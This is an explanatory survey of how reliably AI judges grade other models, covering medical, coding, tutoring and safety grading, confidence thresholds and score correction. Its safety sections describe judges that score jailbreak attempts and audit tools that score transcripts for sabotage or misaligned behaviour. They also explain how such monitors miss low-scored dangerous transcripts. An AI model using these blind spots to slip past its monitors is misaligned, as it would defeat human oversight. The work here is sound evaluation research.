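Developers most need to evaluate their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out what a judge can contribute in that situation.

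In one hypothetical case, a judge ranks newer models in reverse order of accuracy. It marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. The newer models get right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error, so the better the model, the lower its score. Real models' correct answers don't overlap so neatly, but the problem does occur. Using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a large multiple-choice exam, as the answer key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

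A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out. Judge bias is the score a judge gives a model minus the model's true score, and the two measures combine the same errors differently:

agreement rate = 1 − share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

judge bias = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected.

A judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 10 points. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 84%. If the judge's errors on the first are all wrong acceptances and its errors on the second are all wrong rejections, the judge will report 90% and 74%. Without other information, agreement would have to be above 99% on both models to guarantee the right order when they are two points apart. These figures describe the worst case, and a judge with the same bias for every model still ranks them correctly.

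Recent judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracy of 93.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 93.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra with a long prompt, on about 1,200 items. If its "leniency" figures are the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer, Gemini did so in 74 of its 76 errors and Terra in 22 of its 78. On that reading, Gemini overstated the pass rate by about six points and Terra understated it by about three.

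Human labels can correct the bias. The judge scores a large number of responses, experts label a small sample of them, and the average difference on the sample shows how far to adjust the judge's overall score. Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this saves. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own accuracy. The judge then at best doubles the value of the expert labels.

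To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the model's answers. The judge makes 100 errors, as many as the model does. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels used with the judge are as informative as 180 without it.

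In experiments on the multiple-choice exam and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker model. On the exam, the factor was often well below two. The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and better ways of choosing which responses to label may raise the limit a little.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how an unchanged judge performs as the models it evaluates improve. Thirty-five coding agents had each tried to fix the same 250 software faults, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, were given each fault report with the proposed fix and labelled the fault as resolved or unresolved. The judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even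 among failed fixes for the same fault. A follow-up with eight versions of a different agent found the same pattern. Better agents may fail in less obvious ways, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

This undermines the common shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates on the old version of a system and using them to correct its verdicts on the new one. In Li's data, the shortcut raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour between versions. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 50%, a four-point change becomes a 13-point error. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, which accounts for some of the increase in Li's data.

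Labelling the current outputs avoids that problem, but using the judge then saves little work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judges' verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by 5%, about as much as 11% more labels would have. The projects' tests are also an imperfect reference standard, and independent human reviewers have yet to review the fixes.

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those models took an estimated 200 hours. About 7.5% of the feedback they labelled was invalid, because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most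 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

When invalid outputs are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have a high agreement rate. Suppose 5% of 2,000 outputs are invalid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones. Its verdicts match the correct labels on 1,849 outputs, or about 92%, even though it misses 75 of the 100 invalid ones.

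| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,824 | 76 | 1,900 |
| Invalid | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 1,849 of the 2,000 outputs, or 92%. A judge that accepted every output would score 95%. Publishing only the outputs this judge accepted would reduce the share of invalid outputs from 5% to 3.9%, but would discard three valid outputs for every invalid one caught. Kappa, at 0.21, gives a fairer picture, as does the average of sensitivity and specificity, which Dorner and colleagues recommend. That average is about 60% here, compared with 50% for guessing. By their formula, the judge would save fewer than one expert label in 20.

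Choosing judges by agreement rate can favour a judge that catches fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, its agreement rate is 82%, compared with 91% for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback. Which judge is better depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, which is especially important in safety and medical grading.

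Combining judges helped a little. A majority vote of the 14 caught 19% of invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues estimated each model's overall quality more accurately by fitting every judge's sensitivity and specificity to the data, using human labels for five of the models. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. However, their method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. That assumption worked for student feedback but failed for Li's coding agents.

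Some AI judges reject correct answers more often than they accept incorrect ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and matched human raters 88% of the time. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because a correct answer could have been more specific. It rejected 97% of the answers that people had marked incorrect. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude and Gemini judges wrongly rejected items about three times as often as they wrongly accepted them, while GPT-5.4 made the two errors about equally often. To check whether easy questions had inflated its agreement figures, that study left out four questions on which nearly every label was the same. GPT-5.4's kappa fell only from 0.715 to 0.705.

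## Safety and medical grading, where errors cost most

An agreement rate gives a missed suicide warning the same weight as a misjudged summary. To count the harm instead, one can add up

harm = the sum, over all types of item, of (number of items × error rate × harm per error).

Leaving out serious cases can hide most of the harm from a judge's errors while barely changing the agreement rate. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of 900 routine items and 60% of 100 serious ones, and an error on a serious item does 20 times as much harm as an error on a routine one. Overall agreement is 91.5%. Dropping the serious items raises it by only 3.5 points, but errors on those items cause about 95% of the harm.

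### Costly cases and contested cases

Most filters remove items that raters disagree on, so how much harm they hide depends on how often raters disagree on the items where errors do the most harm. Two studies of chatbots' replies to people in distress suggest that the frequency of such disagreement varies with what raters are asked to judge.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark that measures whether chatbots recognise suicide risk and respond safely. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot had checked for suicidal thoughts and guided the user to human help. The clinicians were unanimous on 75% of ratings, with an alpha of 0.77.

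In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health messages and found little agreement. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every quality the psychiatrists rated.

The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, worked for the same company and received feedback between batches. The psychiatrists used five-point scales for broad qualities, such as how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI for a high score, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163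 of the 170 replies that this colleague gave a 4.

Real examples exist for every combination of difficulty and cost:

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear | Whether a chatbot's reply is understandable (raters unanimous on 97% of replies) | Whether a chatbot responds safely to signs of suicide risk, using a detailed form (clinicians unanimous on 75% of ratings) |
| Contested | Which summary of a post about wedding-dress shopping is better (labelers split four to three) | Whether a mental-health reply makes an AI's limits clear (one psychiatrist usually gave a 2 where another gave a 4) |

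Experts do seem to disagree slightly more often about cases where errors do the most harm. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' ratings were typically 0.60 points from their average for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a gap of 0.14 points (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). The psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, although the paper's abstract says they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In a much larger set of medical labels from OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench, physicians split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and 22.5% of all cases. Dropping the cases they split on would remove emergency cases at only a slightly higher rate than others.

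In VERA-MH, the most serious cases were sometimes easier to judge. The AI judge, GPT-4o, agreed more with clinicians when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about suicide, although these subgroups were small. Someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts may be in just as much danger, but the signs are harder to read.

GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority rating (alpha 0.81) more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.77), but a majority rating is easier to agree with than individual ratings. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the panel as one more rater, the panel's alpha was almost unchanged at 0.76.

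Even on this fairly clear task, judges missed many of the worst responses. The four models caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians had marked "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest despite having the highest alpha with the clinicians (0.82), while GPT-5.2 caught the most with a lower alpha (0.78). The confidence intervals for alpha overlap, but as with the feedback on students' programs, choosing a judge by its alpha would have favoured one that missed more.

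The clinicians often disagreed sharply with each other too. In the most common kind of disagreement, 27.5% of the total, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm", because a single item on the form could decide the rating.

The researchers and clinicians behind these results worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and raters from elsewhere might agree less. Jafari and colleagues didn't test an AI judge, and Bentley and colleagues report the judge's agreement by the user's level of risk but not by whether the clinicians disagreed. So neither study shows how well an AI judge does on cases where errors could do serious harm and clinicians disagree.

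### HealthBench and its consensus criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses an AI judge to grade responses in 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, most of which apply to a single conversation. Another 34, which OpenAI calls consensus criteria, cover general matters such as emergency referrals and how a response handles uncertainty. These depend on physicians agreeing about the type of conversation, for instance whether the user has left out important information. Of the 5,000 conversations, 3,671 have at least one consensus criterion.

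OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, on these consensus criteria only. Physicians labelled 29,511 cases, each consisting of one response and one criterion, as "met" or "not met". The measure was macro F1, which averages a score for each label. For "not met", the score is

F1 = 2 × cases both call "not met" / (cases the grader calls "not met" + cases the physician calls "not met").

The score for "met" works the same way. Macro F1 averages the two scores, so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common label. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them on 77% of labels but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

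GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which OpenAI described as about as good as the agreement between physicians. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) repeated the check in *MeditronFO* with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. It scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672. The comparison is fair because it scored both the grader and the physicians against individual physicians' labels.

However, the labels can't show how well a grader handles disputed cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that 94% of cases had labels from exactly two physicians. When two physicians disagree, an excellent grader and one that guesses at random would both agree with 50% of the labels, as in Elangovan and colleagues' simulation. Telling the two graders apart would take more physicians per case or other evidence of which answer was right.

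The consensus criteria also leave out most of what HealthBench grades. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared three graders' scores for the same model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score on the consensus criteria, but on the hard conversations Qwen3's score was more than twice GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 graded a separate set of responses from the same model, but that probably explains little of the difference, since GPT-4.1 never scored that model above 30.0% on the hard subset, even when the model used more reasoning. Anyone who validated Qwen3 on the consensus criteria alone could miss how lenient it was elsewhere. The physicians' labels don't cover the other criteria,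 so they can't be used to determine which grader was right about those.

Many of the physicians' disagreements may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas used other physicians' tags, which recorded uncertainty and its cause in some of the conversations. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where missing context or ambiguous wording caused the uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the pattern resembles the one in the political texts, where a clearer codebook resolved many of the splits.

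The newer HealthBench Professional, by Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), focuses on difficult clinical work. About a third of its examples come from physicians trying to make models fail. Corti, which sells medical AI, reports in *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench* that at least three physicians wrote and settled the criteria for each response over three rounds of review. This should reduce disputes about what a good response contains, but it doesn't show whether an AI grader applies those criteria as a physician would.

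### Clinicians' preferences with disputed pairs left in

In an early study of AI judges in expert fields, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 requests in each field. An AI judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time (0.36 and 0.28 after correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance with two options).

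*MeditronFO* gives newer results and directly measures the effect of dropping disputed items. Its researchers wanted an AI judge to compare medical models' answers to difficult patient cases. At least two clinicians had compared each of 1,325 pairs of answers, and the researchers validated the judge on the 576 pairs where the clinicians were unanimous. An appendix gives the results for all 1,325 pairs.

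| Pairs counted | Judge matches clinicians | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,325 | 61.6% | 0.36 |
| The 576 unanimous pairs | 77.1% | 0.60 |
| The 495 unanimous pairs where clinicians and judge both named a winner | 86.1% | 0.72 |

The two filters together raised agreement by about 24 points, more than the 19 points gained by dropping ties from MT-Bench. Kappa doubled, so chance agreement can't explain the rise. By a rough calculation, the judge's agreement on the disputed pairs was about half. The paper's abstract reports a kappa of 0.56 without mentioning that the disputed pairs were left out. That figure is for a majority vote of three judges on the unanimous pairs.

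The judge still did at least as well as an additional clinician. Over all 1,325 pairs, a clinician matched the most common verdict of the other clinicians 58.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. For a hospital choosing a model, the judge may be a reasonable substitute for a single clinician's opinion, but that opinion is not very dependable on these cases.

Unanimity is also a weak guarantee here, because 402 of the 576 pairs had only two reviewers, who will sometimes agree by chance. The filter affected the model comparison as well as the validation, since the same unanimous pairs supplied the 516 patient cases on which the researchers compared their own models. Clinicians had agreed about other models' answers to those cases, but they might not agree about the new answers. Only three of the 1,325 pairs included an answer from a MeditronFO model.

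The judge agreed with clinicians least about which answer was safer, with a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for the other four criteria, such as clinical soundness and clarity. Clinicians agreed with one another just as little about safety (0.31). The judge called more ties on safety than on any other criterion, and kappa can be low when one verdict dominates, so the disagreement may be smaller than 0.31 suggests. Even so, the overall preference score would be poor evidence that the judge can recognise a dangerous answer.

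A stronger general model didn't help. With reasoning switched off for every judge, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the clinicians on 65.5% of the unanimous pairs, a lower rate than any of the five open models.

### Judging whether a response is harmful

Developers test a model's safeguards by trying to get harmful responses out of it, and AI judges decide which attempts succeeded. Validation studies often report that these judges agree closely with people. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, compared the majority vote of three AI judges with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each of several languages. Agreement averaged about 94%, but the average doesn't show whether the errors were on borderline responses or obvious ones.

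*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results under harder conditions. The study collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models, covering five ways of trying to defeat the models' safeguards. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four specialised safety judges were often close to chance. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, was right 45% of the time on one set of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's responses to the same kind of test.

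Most of the difference between these results and the usual high agreement could come from the choice of cases. The researchers had people label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up the vast majority of responses in such tests. Suppose 90% of responses are refusals that every judge gets right, and the judge being tested is right half the time on the rest. It would agree with people on 95% of all responses, so the coin-flip result and the high agreement can both be correct for the same judge.

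It would be wrong to quote the near-chance accuracy for all responses, or the 95% for the flagged ones. Medical researchers found a similar effect in 2006, when tests looked worse in studies of patients whom a doctor had referred for the test. The flagged responses matter a great deal for safety work because they determine how often an attack appears to succeed, and people judged about 78% of them harmless. An attack method that makes thousands of attempts gives a judge as many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

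The researchers also built an easier benchmark by keeping the 41 of 100 harmful requests whose responses the judges assessed most accurately. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 70% (a caption gives the starting figure as 53%). They present this as a way to make evaluations more reliable, which it may be for comparing two attacks. But they selected requests without considering how dangerous each one was. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the researchers suggest it may be, the easier benchmark will under-represent propaganda. Some of the 13-point rise is probably also luck, because the researchers used the same labels to select the requests and to measure the improvement.

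Borderline responses don't seem to account for all the errors. People rated harm from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. If the judges had erred only on partial compliance, they should still have scored full compliance higher than clear refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the researchers found no consistent relationship between the judges' scores and the human ratings. However, one automatic judge had already misjudged every clear refusal in this dataset, so these refusals may have been unusually misleading.

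The four judges were also older, specialised classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), which tested whether models respond differently to harmful requests in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 for whether a response gave usable harmful help, measured on 185 responses chosen to include extra unsafe ones. Its reliability was stable across the three forms, which shows that changing the language of a request needn't make a good judge unreliable. However, the study used only one annotator, so it has no measure of how well humans agree with each other, and it doesn't separate clear responses from borderline ones.

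*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judges were better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance. The study measured judges' consistency with themselves and one another, without human labels, so it doesn't show which verdicts were right. Bad financial advice can be very costly, and a test set made up of explicit violence would hide judges' weakness at catching it.

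Sometimes the correct verdict on a borderline response depends on whose rules apply. A service for schoolchildren might forbid a discussion of drugs that a medical service would allow. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled data in five languages and found that they mostly applied their default standard of safety, even when instructed to apply a different one. Only borderline items can reveal this fault, since a clear case, such as instructions for a bombing, would get the same verdict under either service's rules.

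### Auditing how a model behaves

Judges also look for misaligned behaviour in long simulated conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions or sabotaging a task. The tool generates many scenarios, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

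To validate the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93, and there were only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to check agreement on any single behaviour. The researchers had also refined the prompts in response to these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

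A rank correlation doesn't test whether a judge and people place transcripts on the same side of a cut-off. If people score three transcripts 7, 8 and 9 and a judge scores them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect. But with a cut-off of 7, people would report the behaviour in all three, and the judge in only one. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently on the low and high groups. They argue that agreement on these groups is what matters, since they mainly use the scores to decide whether a behaviour is present.

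That is reasonable when few transcripts are near the cut-off. If 20 of 100 transcripts clearly show a behaviour and 10 could go either way, the reported rate will be between 20% and 30%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the model from one with a rate of 60%, but not from one with a rate of 25%.

Agreement at the extremes is less reassuring when a developer compares two similar versions of a model, or when a bad behaviour is only beginning to appear, because more of the evidence is then likely to fall in the middle. Gupta and colleagues also found that scenarios with middling average scores were the least stable, because small differences in the conversation could change how the model behaved. Jargon-heavy technical material was one cause of the few cases where the judge scored a transcript low and people scored it high, or the reverse. Such material may be common in tests for sabotage,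 where a missed case could be serious.

Another check of Bloom resembles trying a medical test on the very sick and the very healthy. The researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as forming emotional bonds with users, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so there was no gap to find. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong, deliberate behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can detect faint or unintended versions.

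Anthropic routinely tests new Claude models with Petri, a tool that uses AI judges partly to help people find transcripts to review. According to Anthropic, the judges score each conversation on several aspects of safety, and the most concerning transcripts go to people for review. Exact scores in the middle of the scale matter little if reviewers read far enough down the list. A false alarm takes a few minutes to read. A dangerous transcript with a low score is much worse because nobody reads it, and checking only the flagged transcripts would never uncover the mistake. To measure that risk, people must also read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts.

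## Judges that decide only when confident

A filter on human confidence, like the one in the *RLAIF* check, works only on items that people have already labelled.

A judge's own confidence, by contrast, is available for every new item. A developer can accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other items to a person or a stronger model. If a validation study applies the same rule, its filtered agreement rate describes the verdicts the developer will use. Readers still need to know what share of items the judge decides and what happens to the rest.

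### How often a judge is certain

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) had language models predict which of two answers a particular person would choose, given that person's profile. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, averaged 72.5% accuracy across four datasets. Dong and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to thin profiles, since you can't tell what someone likes to drink from knowing they are a doctor. They then had each model rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and used 80 as the cut-off for "certain". The percentages below come from their counts for GPT-4.

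| Dataset | Right, all items | Share marked certain | Right when certain | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94% | 46% | 94% | 95% |
| Ratings of chatbot replies | 73% | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| Opinion surveys | 63% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Reactions to upsetting news | 59% | 1% | 4 of 4 | 59% |

Dong and colleagues highlight agreement of about 80% on high-certainty items, but on the opinion surveys this excludes five questions in six. Across all four datasets, GPT-4 was certain about 847 of 5,035 items, or 17%. It was right on 86% of those and 64% of the rest.

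GPT-4's certainty did carry information. When the researchers cut the survey profiles down to the person's religion, it was certain about 10 questions instead of 480. Other models were less useful. GPT-3.5 was certain about 97% of the survey questions and right on only 57% of those. Command R+ was certain about two of 3,015 questions and right on both, but two answers are too few to measure accuracy reliably.

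The paper also concludes that GPT-4 outperforms people on items it is certain about. In a sample of 300 survey questions, GPT-4 was right on 38 of the 48 it was certain about (79%), and the majority of three crowdworkers was right on 30 of the 42 they were certain about (71%). That gap could easily be chance, and the two sets of questions were different.

### Choosing a threshold that guarantees agreement

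Dong and colleagues picked their cut-off by hand. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose one that guarantees a given level of agreement:

P(judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here λ is the threshold and α is the disagreement rate that the user will accept. The method needs a calibration set, a sample of items with human labels. It starts from a very strict threshold and works down:

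1. Count the verdicts above the threshold (*n*) and the disagreements with people among them (*k*).
2. Find the highest true disagreement rate that could plausibly have produced so few disagreements. This is the largest *R* for which P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
3. If that rate is no higher than α, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

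The second step builds in a safety margin. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold that lets through 200 verdicts passes only with at most 14 disagreements, so the judge must reach 93% agreement on the calibration set to guarantee 90% on new items. With 50 verdicts, the limit is one disagreement. Without this margin, when Jung and colleagues chose the threshold at which GPT-4 reached 90% on the calibration set, its agreement on new summaries fell below 90% in more than half of 1,000 trials.

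A judge's stated confidence also tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues therefore showed the judge examples of five people's past choices, had it predict each person's verdict, and averaged the predictions. On summaries, this reduced the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with human judges from about 20 points to 4. To save money, they started with a small model and moved to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, only when the previous model wasn't confident enough. If GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either, they left the item undecided.

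With a target of 90%, this system judged 55.7% of the summary pairs. With a target of 85%, it judged 63.2% of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs. It met each target in about 91% of trials, as expected with a δ of 10%.

### The work that remains for people

The guarantee assumes that new items and the calibration set are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild breach of this assumption by calibrating on Arena answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The system still met every target in more than 90% of trials. The table applies the results to 1,000 pairs.

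| Target | Agreement reached | Pairs judged | Disagreements among them | Pairs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 1,000 | 266 | 0 |
| 80% | 80.8% | 721 | 138 | 279 |
| 85% | 85.2% | 554 | 82 | 446 |
| 90% | 90.1% | 318 | 31 | 682 |

At the 90% target, people still have to judge about two-thirds of the pairs, which would be 682,000 out of a million. They also have to label the 500 calibration pairs, so the system saves no human labels until there are about 1,570 pairs to judge.

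The pairs the system declined to judge are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 Arena pairs. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority on pairs the system judged, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. Raters choosing at random would score 69% to 75%, because small groups often agree by chance. One person's verdict on a declined pair is therefore weak evidence, and using several people multiplies the remaining work.

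If nobody reviews the pairs the judge leaves undecided, the confidence threshold also leaves out hard cases. GPT-4 matched people on about 78% of all the Arena pairs. If it matched them on about 90% of the accepted third, it would have matched them on about 72% of the other two-thirds.

The guarantee also applies only to average agreement across accepted items, so a judge can meet it while doing badly on a rare type of item. A judge that matches people on 93% of routine items and 50% of serious ones would still meet a 90% target if one accepted item in twenty were serious. The summary and Arena results also cover only pairs with a human-preferred winner, and nobody knows in advance whether a new pair has one. On Auto-J, a test set that includes ties, GPT-4 matched people on 63.2% of all pairs, and the system could judge only 42.6% of them at an 80% agreement target.

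Later tests of the same approach gave mixed results. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) improved the confidence estimate and used newer open models, with a target of 85% agreement. Agreement reached the target in 94.8% of runs on one dataset and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but only 79.2% on summaries and 51.6% on Anthropic's conversation data, whose labels are noisy.

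### Passing items to a search engine or a stronger judge

Recent systems try to raise coverage. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had the judge compare each pair in both orders and based its confidence on the average of the two results. With errors limited to 10%, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong, and the system accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods. Here too, the error limit is guaranteed only if new items are interchangeable with the calibration items.

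In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the same researchers let a judge search the web and try again when it is unsure whether an answer is factually correct. If it is still unsure, it abstains. With a 20% limit on errors, one judge settled about 45% of a set of trivia questions without searching. When the judge abstains, the system marks the item for human review, but the experiments excluded these items. The proof that errors stay within the limit covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The main method tries many pairs and keeps the best, so the researchers report a stricter version that accounts for this selection.

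*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after an item is passed to a better model. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a verdict and its probability without writing out reasoning, at 0.36% of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. The researchers tested both on 4,850 items from three benchmarks.

| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
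| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

If JEV decides the first group and GPT-6 the second, the combination is right on about 90.2% of items, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. That is a real saving at no loss of accuracy. But 94.7% would be the wrong figure to quote for the whole system, since the 23% of items passed on produce about 58% of its errors. (Some of those "errors" are mistakes in the benchmarks' own labels.)

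Coverage fell sharply on harder questions. In a live test on two new sets of questions with known answers, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to pass on 74% of the pairs. The researchers had set the thresholds with 100 new labels for each set, a protection that a developer who kept an old threshold would have lacked.

### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can't catch errors that a judge makes confidently, and judges differ widely in what share of their errors are of this kind. On JudgeBench, the set of difficult answer pairs built from GPT-4o's attempts, 12% of JEV's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of GPT-6's and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

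JEV's confident verdicts were wrong more often when style was misleading. Their error rate was 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. Confidence was no guide to accuracy on a set of 200 general responses that judges had to check, without a source, for made-up claims. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were right on 54% to 56% of them, with an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.96, and JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the three is usable for that task.

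Disagreement between models is another warning sign, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend using it to choose which texts people should review. In the more reliable of their political studies, a researcher who reviewed every text on which two randomly chosen models differed would read about 11% of the texts but find only a quarter of the disputed ones. Using more models would find more of the disputed texts but give the researcher more to read.

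Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested judges on predicting which version of a product had won a randomised experiment, so their answers could be checked against a known result. It warns that a panel may agree only because its members share assumptions. Li and colleagues cite a similar result, in which three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

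### Correcting the overall score

Someone who wants to know what share of a model's answers is correct doesn't need every verdict to be right. If the judge's error rates are known, a formula can remove their effect on the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, adapts one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

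corrected share = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

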